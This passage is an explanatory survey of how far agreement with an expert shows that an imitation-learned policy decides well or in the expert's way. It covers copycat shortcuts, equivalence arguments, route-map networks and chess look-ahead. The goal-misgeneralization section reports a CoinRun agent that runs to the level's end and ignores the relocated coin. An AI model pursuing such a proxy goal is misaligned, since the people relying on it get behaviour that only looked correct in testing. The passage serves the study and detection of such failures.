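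All these studies could compare agreement with success because someone ran the policies, which may be unacceptable in medicine. *Strictly Batch Imitation Learning by Energy-Based Distribution Matching* (Jarrett and colleagues, 2020) measures returns in simulated control tasks, including CartPole (balancing a pole on a moving cart) and LunarLander (landing a spacecraft). For records from intensive care, it instead measures how well a policy predicts the clinicians' treatment decisions, because no simulator can show what would have happened to those patients under different treatment.

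Success in the simulated tasks is weak evidence that a few more points of agreement with clinicians would help patients. High returns in CartPole show only that a method can learn to balance a pole from a few demonstrations. Hospital records have many of the features that weakened the relationship between agreement and success elsewhere, including several acceptable treatments for the same patient and experts who are sometimes wrong.

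The records include outcomes, such as whether each patient survived, but those outcomes followed the treatment the clinicians chose. Patients for whom the policy agrees with the clinicians may do better because their cases are easier. For example, if both the policy and the clinicians leave mildly ill patients off a ventilator, most of those patients will recover, and agreement will appear to predict survival even if the policy makes poor decisions about the severely ill.

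## Matching the expert by copying its last action

A policy can predict an expert's actions from something that accompanies them instead of from what causes them. Researchers call this *causal confusion*. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) imagine two networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. One receives the whole view from the driver's seat, including a dashboard lamp that lights up when the driver brakes. The other receives the same view with the dashboard covered. Both fit the recordings well, but only the second drives well on the road, because the first has learned to brake when the lamp is on.

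Testing on held-out states doesn't reveal that the policy relies on the brake lamp. The driver controls the brake in every recording, so the lamp predicts braking as well in the held-out states as in the training data. During a rollout, the policy controls the brake instead. The lamp is off at the start, so the policy doesn't brake, and the lamp stays off.

In effect, the lamp shows the driver's last action. Suppose a recording lasts 20 seconds at ten decisions a second, giving 200 frames, and the driver starts or stops braking 8 times. A policy that repeats the driver's previous action is wrong only in the 8 frames where the action changes, so it agrees with the driver in the other 192, or 96%. When it drives alone, starting with the brake off, it repeats its own previous action and so never brakes.

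Balanced accuracy and kappa give a low score to a policy that never brakes, but a high score to one that copies the expert's last action. If the driver brakes in 50 of the 200 frames, in four separate stretches, the copying policy matches 46 of the 50 braking frames and 146 of the 150 others. Its balanced accuracy is about 95% and its kappa is 0.89, yet in a rollout it behaves exactly like the policy that never brakes.

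Copying also scores higher when decisions are more frequent. At 20 decisions a second, the same drive has 400 frames but still 8 changes, so agreement rises to 98%.

### More information, worse driving

de Haan and colleagues tested whether access to the previous action really makes policies worse. They used MountainCar, in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. (They also tested a hopping robot with continuous controls.) Programs trained by reinforcement learning served as the experts.

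Each task had two versions. In the *confounded* version, the policy could see the previous action, as an extra number in MountainCar and as a small digit on the screen in the Atari games. In the ordinary version, random noise replaced the extra number in MountainCar, and the Atari screen had no digit. The networks and the demonstrations were otherwise the same.

In both versions, the policies reached near-zero error on held-out demonstrations. With enough demonstrations, the ordinary policies approached the expert's reward, but the confounded policies needed many more to do as well, or never did. In Pong, the confounded policy had a lower held-out loss than the ordinary one but earned less reward, so choosing between them by held-out loss would have selected the worse policy.

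Recordings alone may not reveal which inputs matter. In MountainCar, the expert's previous action carried 0.65 bits of information about its current action, while the two inputs that caused the expert's choices carried 0.38 and 0.71 bits, so the previous action was a better predictor than one of the real causes. Once de Haan and colleagues took the previous state and action into account, each input added less than 0.03 bits, because the previous state and action largely determine the current state. Someone using a standard statistical search for causes would have concluded that none of the three mattered.

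An experiment can separate them. If someone switches the lamp on by hand and the driver doesn't brake, the lamp isn't a cause of braking. de Haan and colleagues trained one network to act with any combination of its inputs hidden, then searched for the combination that worked best. Choosing the combination by its reward in rollouts worked in all the tasks, although it didn't always recover the full score. They also tried choosing it by agreement with an expert, whom they questioned about states from the policies' own runs. This worked in MountainCar but not in the Atari games, which they believe is because agreement is an imperfect proxy for reward.

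They also point to a more realistic case. Wang, Devin and colleagues (2019), in *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving*, trained policies to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. The policies chose among nine actions: left, straight or right, each combined with fast, slow or stop. One policy received the car's recent path as well as the current scene:

| | With history | Without history |
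|---|---|---|
| Held-out "perplexity" | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
| Collisions | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

The values labeled perplexity in the table are average negative log-likelihoods, so they can be below 1. Converted to perplexity as defined earlier, they are 2.30 with history and 2.69 without. The policy with history predicted the expert better but covered about half the distance and collided nearly twice as often. De Haan and colleagues call this strong evidence that causal confusion is common in realistic driving. The result fits their explanation, but the table doesn't show whether the policy was repeating its own past actions, and the extra input could have hurt its driving in some other way.

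### The copycat problem

Even without a lamp to indicate braking, a policy can work out the expert's last action from two consecutive camera frames, which show whether the car is slowing down and so whether the driver was braking. In *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) call the failure that results from copying this action the *copycat problem*. They give the example of a driver who waits at a red light and pulls away when it turns green. A policy that repeats the driver's last action is wrong only at the moment the driver pulls away, but if it were driving on its own, it would wait at the light forever.

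They expect copying when the expert's actions are strongly correlated over time and the policy can easily recover past actions from what it observes. This would explain why, in earlier work, adding past frames improved the likelihood of held-out demonstrations but lowered the reward in rollouts. Ordinary overfitting can't be the reason, since it would have made the held-out predictions worse.

Wen and colleagues looked for copying in six simulated robot tasks with continuous controls. They hid the robots' velocities and gave the policy the joint positions at two consecutive moments. Then they trained a small network to predict each action from the previous nine. In all six tasks, it predicted the cloned policy's actions more accurately than the expert's. For the hopping robot, its error was about an eighth as large on the cloned policy's runs as on the expert's. The more predictable a policy's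 actions were compared with the expert's, the less reward it tended to earn. Some simulated cheetahs never started to move, much like the robot arm in Cowling's tests.

To discourage copying, Wen and colleagues trained the policy to discard information about the previous action unless it also helped to predict the current one. For the hopping robot, one version of this method had about ten times the held-out error of ordinary cloning but raised the average reward from 293 to 683. Choosing between the two policies by held-out error would have favored ordinary cloning, despite its lower reward.

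Removing the history altogether is not a good general remedy, because it removes useful information along with the shortcut. In five of the six tasks, ordinary cloning scored higher with two consecutive observations than with one, since a single set of joint positions doesn't show how fast the robot is moving.

### Confounded Atari tests

Later researchers turned the digit on the Atari screen into a standard test. Park, Seo and colleagues (2021) used it in 27 games in *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*. In confounded Pong, they tracked the policy's accuracy on five held-out demonstrations and found that it did not correspond to the policy's game score. This is more direct evidence about action agreement than the Pong result of de Haan and colleagues, which concerned the loss.

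Their remedy hides random groups of similar-looking image features during training, so the policy can't depend on any one object. It raised the average score in confounded Pong from 3.2 to 14.2, where 21 is a perfect win. Across all 27 games, the average score rose from 73% to 106% of a human reference score.

Other groups have used records of where human players looked. In *Efficiently Guiding Imitation Learning Agents with Human Gaze*, Saran, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found that ordinary behaviour cloning lost an average of 47.8% of its score over 20 games when past actions appeared on the screen. The loss was 34.0% when training also rewarded the network for responding to the areas where people had looked.

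Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, tested a similar method on 15 games. Ordinary cloning scored lower in all 15 when the digit was visible, by about 30% on average. These four games show how much the effect varied:

| Game | Cloning, no digit | Cloning with digit | Gaze method with digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DemonAttack | 733.9 | 263.2 | 436.7 |
| Qbert | 8,645.8 | 3,597.1 | 5,839.8 |
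| Frostbite | 1,652.0 | 990.7 | 1,601.9 |
| Freeway | 22.43 | 22.14 | 22.77 |

The gaze method recovered nearly all of the loss in Frostbite but only about a third of it in DemonAttack. The digit is also an unusually easy shortcut to discourage with gaze data, because players have no reason to look where it appears. Banayeeanzade and colleagues acknowledge that their method isn't designed for the copycat problem, where the shortcut comes from comparing frames over time.

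Tests with an added digit show that a policy will use a shortcut if one is available, but not how often ordinary recordings contain one. Park and colleagues' method also outperformed the alternatives they tested in the original games, without the added digit, so some of the confusion may occur naturally.

### Whether larger models copy less

Yue, Salia and colleagues studied copying in a much larger system, Pixels2Play, in *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning* (2026). The model learned to play more than 40 video games from over 8,300 hours of human play. It chooses keyboard and mouse actions 20 times a second, so repeating the last action is usually a good guess.

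They nevertheless gave the model its past actions as input. With this input, it held a key down for several frames before switching, as people do, and played in a more human way than a model that received only images. They saw strong causal confusion when they had little training data, and also when the main network predicted actions directly instead of through a separate action decoder.

To study the effect of network depth, they built a small braking problem. The policy receives five inputs: whether there is an obstacle, whether it braked in the previous step, and three random numbers. The right rule is to brake whenever there is an obstacle. Because obstacles stay in view for several frames, having just braked is also a good predictor of braking. Yue and colleagues measured

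c = log p(brake | obstacle, lamp off) − log p(brake | no obstacle, lamp on)

A policy that brakes with probability 0.9 in the first situation and 0.01 in the second has a c of 4.5. A copying policy with probabilities of 0.05 and 0.95 has a c of −2.9. The two situations are exactly those in which an expert would start or stop braking, so c excludes the frames where copying gives the right answer. However, c depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, so a policy with probabilities of 0.001 and 0.000001 has a c of 6.9 even though it hardly ever brakes.

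Deeper networks learned the right rule faster. A network with no hidden layers can represent the rule but made no progress towards learning it, so its failure came from training rather than a lack of capacity.

For the full model, Yue and colleagues replaced about half of the image frames with frames from other scenes in the same game and left the action history unchanged. Their *causality score* is the KL divergence between the model's predictions before and after the swap. A model that only copied past actions would predict the same thing both times and score zero.

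The models ranged from 150 million to 1.2 billion parameters, and their training sets from 30 million to 500 million frames. When each model was scored at the point in training where its test loss was lowest, the score generally rose with model and dataset size. On the smallest dataset, however, larger models did not reliably score higher.

The score also kept rising after the models had begun to overfit. At some stages of training, a 600-million-parameter model trained on 30 million frames scored higher than the same model trained on 500 million. Yue and colleagues therefore recommend reading the score together with the test loss. The score may rise because overfitted models tend to be more confident, so changing the images shifts their probabilities further.

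A high score shows that the model depends on the images, but not that it depends on the right part of them. A driving policy that braked whenever the dashboard lamp was lit would score well, because swapping the frames would change whether the lamp was lit. The result is good evidence that larger models trained on more data rely less exclusively on the action history, but weaker evidence that they have learned what causes the player's actions.

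Pixels2Play also shows that poor live performance can have causes other than copying the last action. Early versions did well on recordings but badly in live games. Yue and colleagues traced the gap to video processing by giving the model compressed and uncompressed versions of the same video, a check worth making before blaming the policy. The training frames had gone through lossy compression, while the live frames had not. The training and live programs also shrank images with different functions, whose results looked the same to a person but changed the model's output. Using the same resizing function in both programs and adding more variety to the training images reduced the gap.

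In another comparison, Yue and colleagues first trained a model on about ten times as much unlabelled video, using actions that a separate model had inferred. Its test loss was much lower than that of a model trained on the labelled data alone, but human judges did not significantly prefer its live play. They suspect that the unrelated videos taught it movements that looked out of place in a particular game.

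### When more data cannot remove the shortcut

In the braking problem, the recordings show that copying is wrong every time an obstacle appears while the lamp is off, because the expert then brakes. More data adds more of these cases, and a larger model can fit them better.

*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where the shortcut fits the training data perfectly. To improve a robot without retraining its main model, a small network adds a correction to each action. The network learns from moments when a human operator takes over, and its target is the operator's action minus the main model's action.

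If the small network receives the main model's action as an input, it can learn to do the whole task itself, leaving the main model with no effect. Suppose the main model would move the gripper 5 millimetres and the operator moves it 7, so the target is +2. The small network can produce this by predicting the operator's full movement from the images and subtracting 5. Adding the main model's 5 back cancels the subtraction, and the robot moves 7.

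Guo and colleagues prove that, with this input, learning the correction is equivalent to cloning the operator from scratch. For any training set, the two problems have the same lowest possible loss, and every solution to one gives a solution to the other. They conclude that this is a shortcut "which no amount of data removes".

They tested the effect in a simulated task of placing a soft pad on a target. The main model succeeded in 57.5% of attempts. Adding corrections raised this to 95.0% when the small network did not receive the main model's action, but lowered it to 40.0% when the network did. With only tens of attempts per version, the drop from 57.5% to 40.0% could be chance, but the gap between 95.0% and 40.0% is too large to be chance.

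This doesn't contradict the Pixels2Play results, because the problem is structured differently. The theorem also allows that more data could make the small network a better clone of the operator, though it would still be a clone. In practice, the harm comes from training a small network to learn a whole task from a few corrections.

Ordinary recordings can also contain a perfect shortcut. If the camera saves each frame just after the driver presses the pedal, the lamp matches the driver's action in all 200 frames, including the 8 where the action changes. More recordings made the same way would still contain no frame where the shortcut fails.

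### Tests that expose copying

The easiest check is to score a rule that always repeats the expert's previous action. If this *repeat-last-action baseline* reaches 96% agreement, a policy's 97% is much less impressive. In chess the baseline scores zero, because a piece that has just moved is no longer on the square it moved from. The gain that chess models get from move history therefore can't come from repeating the last move.

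A policy can also fall below the baseline and still be the better driver, so it helps to score the frames where the expert changes action separately. In this example, one policy copies and the other responds to traffic but sometimes brakes needlessly:

| | Expert repeats its action (192 frames) | Expert changes its action (8 frames) | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying policy | 192 matches | 0 matches | 96% |
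| Responsive policy | 182 matches | 7 matches | 94.5% |

The copying policy has the higher total agreement, but it misses all 8 of the expert's changes of action because it never responds to anything. Frames where the expert's action changes are also useful in training. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2021) gave them extra weight in *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning*, and their method outperformed every earlier method they compared in simulated robot tasks. In a driving simulator, the extra weight allowed policies to learn successfully from past frames.

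Measuring agreement only on frames where the expert changes action is not a sufficient test. With two actions, a policy that always does the opposite of the expert's last action matches the expert on all 8 changes and on none of the other 192 frames. Changes are also rare. If a policy matches 70% of them, estimating that figure to within 5 points takes about 320 independent changes, or 8,000 frames at the rate in the example.

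If a policy brakes a tenth of a second after the driver, the test counts it as missing the change, though the delay may be harmless. Accepting a match within a few frames fixes this, but it also lets the copying policy score a match. Once the driver has braked, the next recorded frame shows the lamp on, and the copying policy brakes one frame late. A tester who accepts late matches therefore has to hide the lamp, or whatever else reveals the expert's new action, during the extra frames.

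A tester can check directly whether the policy depends on the lamp by altering its inputs. The tester shows the policy an obstacle with the lamp off, then an empty road with the lamp on. A policy that responds to the road brakes only in the first case. This test works even when the lamp matches the driver's action in every recorded frame, where neither the baseline nor the change frames would reveal the dependence.

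In ordinary Pong, Park and colleagues found that a policy trained on the full screen did badly when they covered the score. This could simply be because the images were unfamiliar. But a policy trained with the score covered still played well when the score was visible, so it had learned to play without depending on that part of the screen.

A policy is sometimes correct to respond to altered history, because past frames show how fast things are moving, and a person who has just pressed a key usually holds it for a while. The tester therefore has to decide which changes in the input shouldn't affect the expert's choice. That is easy for a dashboard lamp, but for a player's own recent actions, the tester may have to ask the player.

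## Whether the same choices show the same way of deciding

Once a tester has ruled out a policy that merely repeats the expert's last action, a high agreement score can look like evidence that the policy decides as the expert does. The argument has three premises:

1. The policy chooses the expert's action in many varied states.
2. Neither luck nor copying explains the matches.
3. The best remaining explanation is that the policy reaches its choices in the same way as the expert.

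Few policies match their experts perfectly, partly because many experts are inconsistent. Even a perfect score supports the conclusion that a policy decides the way its expert does only if the test includes states where other ways of deciding would lead to a different action.

Suppose a driver brakes when the gap to the vehicle in front is short. A policy might use the same rule, or it might brake when the vehicle in front looks large in the camera image. The two rules usually agree, but a distant lorry can look larger than a nearby motorcycle. If H is the hypothesis that the policy uses the driver's rule and R is the rival, the odds after watching the policy's actions are

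odds(H : R) = prior odds × Πᵢ [p(aᵢ | sᵢ, H) / p(aᵢ | sᵢ, R)]

where the product runs over the test states. Wherever both rules predict the same action, the ratio is 1 and the match leaves the odds unchanged.

Suppose the two rules agree in 990 of 1,000 test states, and a policy using either one departs from that rule 5% of the time. The policy's actions in those 990 states provide no evidence about which rule it uses. In each of the other ten, an action that fits the driver's rule multiplies the odds that the policy uses that rule by 0.95/0.05 = 19, so ten such actions multiply them by about six trillion. An agreement count gives all 1,000 states equal weight, so without errors a policy using the driver's rule would score 100% and one using the other rule would score 99%.

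### Weak and strong equivalence

Two decision-makers could agree in every possible state and still reach their decisions in different ways. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn distinguished two kinds of equivalence. *Re: Pylyshyn: Against Imagery*, a message in a University of Southampton discussion archive, explains them briefly. Two systems are *weakly equivalent* if they produce the same outputs from the same inputs, and *strongly equivalent* if they also run the same program. Strongly equivalent systems can run on different hardware.

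A held-out test covers only a sample of states, so it doesn't establish even weak equivalence. To infer a shared way of deciding from a high score, a tester has to argue that the agreement extends to all the other states, and then that the policy and the expert use the same program to choose their actions.

Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, shows why it is difficult to infer how someone decides from the choices they make. Suppose the formula X + Y predicts a clinician's judgements from two test scores, X and Y, with 95% accuracy. For positive scores, √(X² + Y² + 2XY) predicts them equally well because it always equals X + Y, even though calculating it also requires squaring, multiplying and taking a root. The same is true of discrete actions, since a policy that brakes when X + Y exceeds 10 will agree in 100% of states with one that brakes when the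 square root exceeds 10.

Hoffman took the word "paramorphic" from mineralogy. Calcite and aragonite are both CaCO₃, but their crystals have different structures. The formula is correct and useful for many purposes, but it does not describe the structure. Hoffman thought that an equation that predicts a clinician's judgements is an incomplete description of the clinician in the same way, and that even perfect prediction would not mean that someone had "discovered" the mental process.

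Asking an expert how they decide doesn't necessarily settle whether a model decides the same way. One psychologist rated how sociable people were from eight personality scores, and described looking for an overall pattern in which some scores mattered only in combination. Hoffman built a model that included those combinations, and its predictions correlated at 0.88 with the psychologist's ratings. A weighted sum of the scores reached 0.91. The psychologist may have been wrong about how they made the ratings, or a weighted sum may approximate a more complicated process well. The correlations can't distinguish between these explanations, and Hoffman warns against drawing general conclusions from a single case.

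### What agreement on new states rules out

Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, imagines a machine that holds typed conversations of up to an hour. Its programmers have listed every sensible conversation that fits into that time. When a person types a sentence, the machine picks a listed conversation that starts with that sentence and types the next line. After each reply, it picks one that starts with everything typed so far. Its answers are always sensible, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every answer in advance. A driving policy of this kind would be a table listing the driver's choice for every possible camera image.

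The obvious objection is that the machine would be too large. Block considers an estimate that an hour's conversation would require about 10¹⁵⁰⁰ entries, far more than there are particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because his argument is about the concept of intelligence. That reply doesn't help someone testing a real policy, which has to fit in a computer.

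For real policies, agreement on new states is good evidence against a lookup table. In the chess data described earlier, 22.5% of test positions also appear in the training games. A table that gave the right answer for all of those and a random legal move elsewhere would match about 25% of moves. Models of human play match more than half, even on tests that leave out the openings, so they must have learned something that carries over to new positions.

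A policy can match an expert's choices without using the expert's method. Block describes a computer that simulates a person by calculating the path of every particle in the person's body. It wouldn't need a list of answers and could respond to new situations indefinitely. Block doubts that it would be intelligent. Even if it would be, calculating particle paths is a different procedure from weighing reasons, although both would produce the same behaviour.

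Testing on new states also fails to expose a policy that is secretly relaying an expert's choices. In another of Block's examples, someone who knows nothing about chess plays two grandmasters at once, taking white against one and black against the other. The player passes each grandmaster's moves on to the other, and so plays brilliantly. Agreement with a grandmaster would be 100% even if every position were new. A tester would have to cut the connection, which for a learned policy means checking that its inputs contain no trace of the expert's current choice.

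A large number of states doesn't guarantee a demanding test either. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. The game has about 10²¹ possible boards, but a program that ignores the board and picks a column at random still makes a legal move in more than 99% of them, because a column is rarely full. This example is about legal moves, but agreement with an expert can mislead in the same way, as it did for the policy that never brakes.

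Philosophers still dispute Block's conclusion. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. If so, some test of behaviour could detect that lack, though counting matches might not. Block would accept Martians as intelligent even if their minds processed information quite differently from ours, so a policy can decide differently from its expert without deciding badly.

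### The same choices with different goals

If a coin always lies at the right-hand end of a video game level, a player who wants the coin and a player who wants to reach the right-hand end will press the same buttons. Their agreement is 100% on every recording. More recordings of such levels would not distinguish the two goals, because the likelihood ratio is 1 in every state. Running the policy in those levels would not distinguish them either, since any run that reaches the end also gets the coin.

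This is an example of a general problem in inverse reinforcement learning. Ng and Russell, in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000), pointed out that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. For instance, if every state earned the same reward, every policy would be optimal, including the expert's. Researchers therefore need further assumptions to choose a reward function, and the choice matters when the environment changes.

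*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) tested this with the game CoinRun. It trained an agent by reinforcement learning on levels with the coin at the right-hand end, then moved the coin to random places. The agent still dodged obstacles and ran to the end of the level, but it generally ignored the coin.

Counting coins alone could make an agent look partly successful even if it isn't seeking the coin. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The standard agent didn't seek the coin and would run straight past it, so most of the coins it collected were probably just in its way.

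The remedy is to train on varied levels in which the two goals require different actions. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with the coin placed anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to find it anywhere in the level. These agents learned from rewards rather than demonstrations, but the same ambiguity applies to a policy trained on recordings of a person playing.

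### Good routes without a good map

Vafa and colleagues looked for a similar gap in networks that predict routes through Manhattan. Each training example gave a starting point, a destination and a list of turns. One network learned from shortest routes, so its expert was in effect a route-finding program with a complete street map. For pairs of places outside its training data, 97% of its routes were the shortest route. Matching a whole route is a stricter test than matching single turns, because the network has to get every turn right.

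Then they forced detours by replacing the network's turn, at random moments, with the legal turn to which it gave the lowest probability. A program with a map would work out a new route. The network produced a valid route in 99% of cases without detours, in 66% when detours replaced 1% of turns, and in 6% when they replaced 10%.

They also tested a larger network trained on random walks through the same streets. It handled detours much better, but a map they reconstructed from its routes contained streets with impossible directions. It also did poorly on a *compression* test, which checks whether a network allows the same continuations after two routes that reach the same intersection with the same destination ahead. Vafa and colleagues concluded that the networks were very far from recovering the real street map.

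Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, reached a different conclusion about the random-walk network by examining its *activations*, the numbers a network computes while processing an input. They found a distinct pattern of activations for nearly every intersection. To check whether the network used these patterns, they removed the pattern for the taxi's real position and added the one for another intersection next to the destination. In 93% of 200 cases, the network then chose the turn that would have been right from the other intersection, which it never did without the edit.

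| | Shortest-route network | Random-walk network | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next turn is legal | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | Vafa and colleagues |
| Compression score (1 is perfect) | 0.10 | 0.50 | Vafa and colleagues |
| Valid routes with 10% forced detours | 6% | 100% | Vafa and colleagues |
| Intersections identified reliably from activations | 12.7% | 99.6% | Beckmann and colleagues |
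| Next intersection recovered from activations | 23.5% | 89.2% | Beckmann and colleagues |

Since the random-walk network has such a good map, its mistakes may come from overlap between its patterns for different intersections. The patterns for thousands of intersections share a few hundred dimensions. Late in a long trip, far from the destination, the signal for the current position weakens, and the pattern for another intersection can become the strongest. The network then chooses a turn that is legal at that other intersection but not at the current one. Strengthening the correct signal raised success in the hardest detour test from 63.1% to 71.9%, which supports this explanation, but many failures remained. Beckmann and colleagues also examined 146 pairs of routes in the compression test. The network had located the taxi correctly at the end of both routes in every pair, including the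 94 that failed.

The shortest-route network produced excellent routes but showed little sign of a map. It might store one in a form that these methods can't read, but that is less likely because it collapsed under detours. The random-walk network had an accurate map but still made turns that suggested it didn't. Inferring the process from behaviour can therefore lead to the wrong conclusion that a network has a map, or that it lacks one.

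Both networks also contained what Beckmann and colleagues call a *goal compass*, a signal for the direction of the destination that influenced their turns. Neither expert needs one, because a shortest-route program compares the total lengths of routes, and a random walk presumably has no destination except the place where it stops. The compass can still help a network predict the random walk, because each example names the destination at the start, and a walk that ended in the north must have gone north overall.

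### A network that imitates a search

Human experts pose a further difficulty because nobody knows exactly how they decide. Leela Chess Zero avoids this problem because its network learned from a search program that tries out many continuations before it moves. The network receives one position and produces its move probabilities in a single pass through 15 layers, without any outside search. The question is whether the network also looks ahead during that pass.

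Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, found that the network looks ahead in some positions. They selected about 22,500 puzzles that it solved and a weaker network did not, because simple rules of thumb were less likely to be enough to solve them. The network keeps separate activations for each square of the board. Jenner and colleagues took the activations for one square from a slightly altered position and inserted them into the original calculation. When the square was the destination of the player's second move, after the opponent's reply, this reduced the log-odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average, enough to cut a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect among unrelated squares averaged 0.55.

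They also trained a simple predictor on the network's activations, and it identified the future move's destination with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% using an untrained copy of the network. The intervention is stronger evidence, since a network can contain information that doesn't affect its choices. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reports that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and about more than one line of play, though the extent varies greatly between positions.

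The network and the search program therefore both look ahead, but the search visits positions one after another and counts its visits, while the network does everything in one fixed pass. Jenner and colleagues do not have a precise description of how the network does this. Whether the two decide "in the same way" depends on whether the comparison includes these differences in procedure or only the fact that both look ahead.

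A network can find the right move by looking ahead and still play a different one. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the network would choose after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer favoured the right move but the final output did not, and found that the signs of look-ahead were still present. The later layers had shifted towards safer play, and in 68.3% of cases the network replaced the winning move, usually a check or a capture, with a quiet one. Weakening one of the preferences for safer play restored the right move in 71.7% of the puzzles.

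The search program would have found the answer in nearly all of these positions, so an agreement test would count them as mismatches. The network did look ahead, but another part of its calculation overrode the result, so someone could wrongly conclude from these mismatches that it cannot look ahead. The network still solves most puzzles, so its successes don't reveal this conflict.

### Behaviour and brain activity

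When the expert is a person, researchers can't edit activations in the same way, but they can record brain activity. Botos, Kumar and colleagues (2026) used data from 32 people who learned unfamiliar video games in a brain scanner in *Reason to Play*. The researchers also had eight language models play the same games from text descriptions. These models write out their reasoning before acting, and like the people, they had to discover the rules by playing.

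Botos and colleagues compared how many steps people and programs needed before first winning a level, rather than how often their actions matched. Their distance measure is 0 when the two distributions of step counts are identical. The language model closest to people, DeepSeek V4-Pro, scored 0.28, while a conventional reinforcement learning program scored 3.07 because it needed far more practice.

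The resemblance weakened after the first win, so a test that stopped there would have missed the difference. People needed a median of 32 steps to win the same level again, while the language models' medians ranged from 45 to 88. Some models repeated their first winning route exactly, including unnecessary detours they had identified in their written reasoning. Larger models did this less, and the DeepSeek models hardly did it.

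Botos and colleagues gave the models the game states that each person had seen and used the models' activations to predict that person's brain signals. In visual areas, the best models' predictions correlated with the measured signals at about 0.07 to 0.10, while the best reinforcement learning program stayed below 0.015. A correlation of 0.10 corresponds to only 1% of the variation in the signal, but brain scans are noisy and nobody knows how high a perfect model could score.

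We can learn little from these results about how people and models decide. Botos and colleagues recorded the model's activations before it had produced any reasoning or action, and cutting the game history to a tenth of its length hardly changed the predictions. They conclude that the match reflects how the models represent the current state of the game, not how they plan or learn. The model that learned most like people also wasn't the best at predicting brain activity, so neither measure can replace the other.

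### Errors, thinking times, altered states and human judges

Inspecting a network's activations takes specialist work, and some developers don't let outsiders see them. Several tests that use only the policy's behaviour can still provide more evidence than a total agreement score.

Matched errors are often more informative than matched successes, because any competent player tends to find a good move. Suppose the expert plays a winning move that a policy deciding the same way would play 95% of the time, and a competent policy deciding differently would play 90% of the time. A match then multiplies the odds that the learned policy decides like the expert by only about 1.06. If the expert instead makes an unusual blunder that the first policy would make 20% of the time and the second 1% of the time, a match multiplies those odds by 20.

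A tester can also count how often the expert and the policy err in the same states. If each errs in 200 of 1,000 states, independent errors would overlap in about 40. An overlap of 150 is far more than chance would produce, and gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.69. Some of that overlap could come from states that are hard for everyone, so it helps to check whether the wrong actions are also the same. Behaviour cloning also trains the policy on the expert's mistakes, so the policy may reproduce a tired player's blunders without having anything that corresponds to tiredness. Shared errors in situations unlike the training data, such as a new time limit, are better evidence that the two decide in the same way.

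An expert's thinking times can show which decisions they find difficult. A network with a fixed number of layers does the same amount of calculation for every position, so its running time doesn't show which ones are difficult for it. Training it to predict human thinking times would add another output to match without showing how it chooses moves. Models that write out their reasoning are easier to compare with the expert. In one run that Botos and colleagues examined, the model wrote its longest reasoning at the start of an attempt and when something new happened, and wrote little during routine play.

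Even if two systems took equally long to decide, they might be deciding in different ways. Hoffman's square-root formula takes longer than simple addition on a computer where every arithmetic operation takes the same time, but the two could take equally long on a computer with a special circuit for the formula. To infer the program from the time, a tester has to know which operations are basic for the machine. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* argues that psychologists can't use processing times or verbal reports to choose between computational models of the mind unless the states in those models correspond to types of brain state. On this view, psychologists need to study the brain alongside behaviour.

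Altering states lets the tester choose situations where rival explanations predict different actions, such as a moved coin, a forced detour, or a nearby motorcycle in place of a distant lorry. Jenner and colleagues automated a similar choice by generating many small changes to each chess position and keeping those that strongly affected Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network's. A tester could use the same kind of filter to find states where a simple rival rule fails, then ask the expert what to do there. The results need careful scoring. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* separates agents that die or get stuck from agents that reach the end of the level without the coin, because only reaching the end shows that a competent agent was pursuing something else.

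In a blind comparison, judges watch recordings without knowing which come from the expert and which from the policy. They can notice things that don't show up in a count of single actions, such as hesitation, repeated mistakes or a plan abandoned halfway. But judges can also be fooled. Block recalls a simple 1960s program that imitated a psychiatrist by reacting to keywords, and says the inventor's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Judges can also wrongly reject an intelligent machine because its style seems mechanical.

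The number of comparisons also matters. If judges correctly pick out the human in 50 of 100 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for their accuracy is about 40% to 60%, so they may still tell the human from the policy slightly better than chance. Judges who know which shortcuts the policy might use, and who can choose the situations they watch, test the policy harder than judges who see a few ordinary minutes of play.
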